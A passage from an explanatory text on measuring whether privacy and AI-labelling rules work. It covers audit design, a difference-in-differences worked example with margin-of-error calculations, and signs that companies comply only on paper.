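Nearly all public certificates now appear in the logs, while about half of the sites that researchers tested respond properly to GPC. The difference in the chance of detection probably explains much of this gap. Chrome checks for the timestamps on every visit to a site and imposes the penalty at once, but California's investigators have to examine companies one by one. Chrome's check is easy because the proof arrives with the certificate, whereas no browser can see what an advertising company does with data after receiving it.

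### A test procedure for an AI rule

California will require platforms to read and show origin records starting on January 1, 2027, so an auditor who wants to measure the rule's effect has less than four weeks to collect a baseline.

1. Fix the outcome in writing. For example, a post counts as labelled only if someone scrolling through the app sees, without clicking, that AI made the image.
2. Create one large batch of files with popular AI tools and divide it at random between the rounds. This keeps a newer generator with better marks from looking like a better platform. Add some genuine photographs, because a platform could score 100% by labelling everything.
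3. Post and view the files as ordinary users would, from ordinary accounts, on phones as well as computers, without telling the platforms. Automated visits can mislead, since some websites detect them and behave differently.
4. Measure at least twice before the rule starts and twice afterwards.
5. Do the same, on the same days, for a group that the rule doesn't cover.

Several rounds of measurement are better than two because they show when the change happened. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) followed popular websites across the EU as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. The share with cookie notices rose by 16 percentage points between January and the end of May, but by only 1.1 points from June to November. A jump that stops soon after the deadline is much easier to credit to the law than a steady rise.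 According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), studies also found fewer outside companies of certain types on websites after the GDPR, but it remained unclear whether the law was responsible.

Choosing the uncovered group is the hardest step. California's rule doesn't cover platforms with fewer than two million monthly users, but these platforms also have fewer engineers and may improve more slowly for that reason. The auditor could look at the same large platforms from another state, but companies often apply one state's rule everywhere. In 2023 Tran and colleagues viewed 1,016 websites from five states and found that 581 showed a link for opting out of data sales when viewed from at least one state. Most of these sites also showed the link in Illinois, which had no comparable law. When companies apply a rule where it isn't required, the uncovered group improves too, and the test underestimates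 the rule's effect.

AI labelling also allows a comparison within a single platform. California's duty covers only files that arrive with a recognized origin record, so the auditor could post some files with their records and others without them. If labels became more common only on the files with records, the platform had probably built a tool to read those records, as the law requires. If labels increased equally on both, better detection software would be the more likely cause.

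A regulator can get even better evidence by randomizing. It can't investigate every company at once, so it could send its first warning letters to a random half of the companies it suspects and compare the two halves before writing to the rest. Some companies would get a few months' grace by luck, but they would probably have got it anyway while waiting for an investigator.

### An invented audit with 100 posts per group

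Suppose an auditor posts 100 AI images on covered platforms and 100 on uncovered ones before a rule takes effect, then repeats the test a year later with 200 new images from the same batch.

| Group | Labelled before | Labelled after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered platforms | 33% | 60% | +27 points |
| Uncovered platforms | 33% | 45% | +12 points |

The uncovered platforms improved without the rule, perhaps because of better software or bad press. If the covered ones would have improved by the same amount, the rule added the rest:

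effect = (60 − 33) − (45 − 33) = 15 points.

Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assumption is more believable if the groups changed by similar amounts over several rounds before the rule.

The estimate also depends on luck, because another 100 images might have got a few more labels or a few less. For a share p in a sample of n posts, the variance, a measure of this random variation, is p(1 − p)/n. The estimate uses four samples, so their variances add up:

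standard error = √[(0.33 × 0.67 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.33 × 0.67 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 100] ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 points.

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 19 points. The estimated effect is 15 points, give or take 19, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 34. If the rule had no effect, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would still occur about 12% of the time.

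Labeling on the covered platforms rose by 27 points, with a margin of error of 13. An auditor who looked only at those platforms would have announced a clear success. The rise is statistically sound, but it doesn't show whether the rule caused it.

With about 325 posts per group in each round, or 1,300 in all, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 15 points. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 1,430 posts per group in each round, or more than 5,700 in all.

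Even these numbers are optimistic, because they treat every post as a separate piece of evidence. A platform that can read OpenAI's marks will usually label all of OpenAI's images, so the twentieth such image reveals little that the first didn't. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of posts per platform and r measures how alike the results on one platform are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 posts on each of five platforms and r = 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large, and the margin in the example grows from 19 points to about 41. Adding platforms would then help much more than adding posts. But only a handful of large platforms exist, so a single company's decision, such as Meta's plan to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, could change the whole result.

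Companies may also start complying before the deadline. If the covered platforms had already added some labels when the auditor took the baseline, the estimate would leave out that part of the rule's effect. An earlier baseline, such as Indicator's March 2026 audit, would reduce this problem.

### Signs of compliance on paper only

A company can get a misleadingly good score by changing only what the auditor measures. The GPC cases suggest several things to look for.

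- A control is present but doesn't work. The vehicle maker Polaris had a "Decline All" button, and investigators saw the site activate a Meta tracking pixel when they used it, as De La Torre (2026) reports in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*. An AI platform might likewise let users declare that a video is synthetic and then show viewers no label.
- The sender keeps a correct record that never reaches the recipient. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of the advertisers in their first crawl never received a privacy string. For AI content, the auditor should download the published file and check whether the origin record is still there.
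- Two statements by the same company conflict. In the 2022 crawl, 54 sites had a string saying that California's privacy law didn't apply to them, and also displayed the opt-out link that the law required.
- The company relies on a supplier and hasn't tested the result. Four of the site operators who answered Zimmeck and colleagues said that they left GPC to their consent software. The webXray audit found one such product that failed to honor the signal more than 90% of the time.
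- The system works only where the company expects an inspection. Hertz's order requires tests of its live websites as well as its internal test versions, on different browsers and phones. An AI auditor should use new accounts and files that the company hasn't seen.
- The company publishes a total without a denominator. "We labelled ten million AI videos" could describe nearly all the AI videos on a platform or a small fraction of them.
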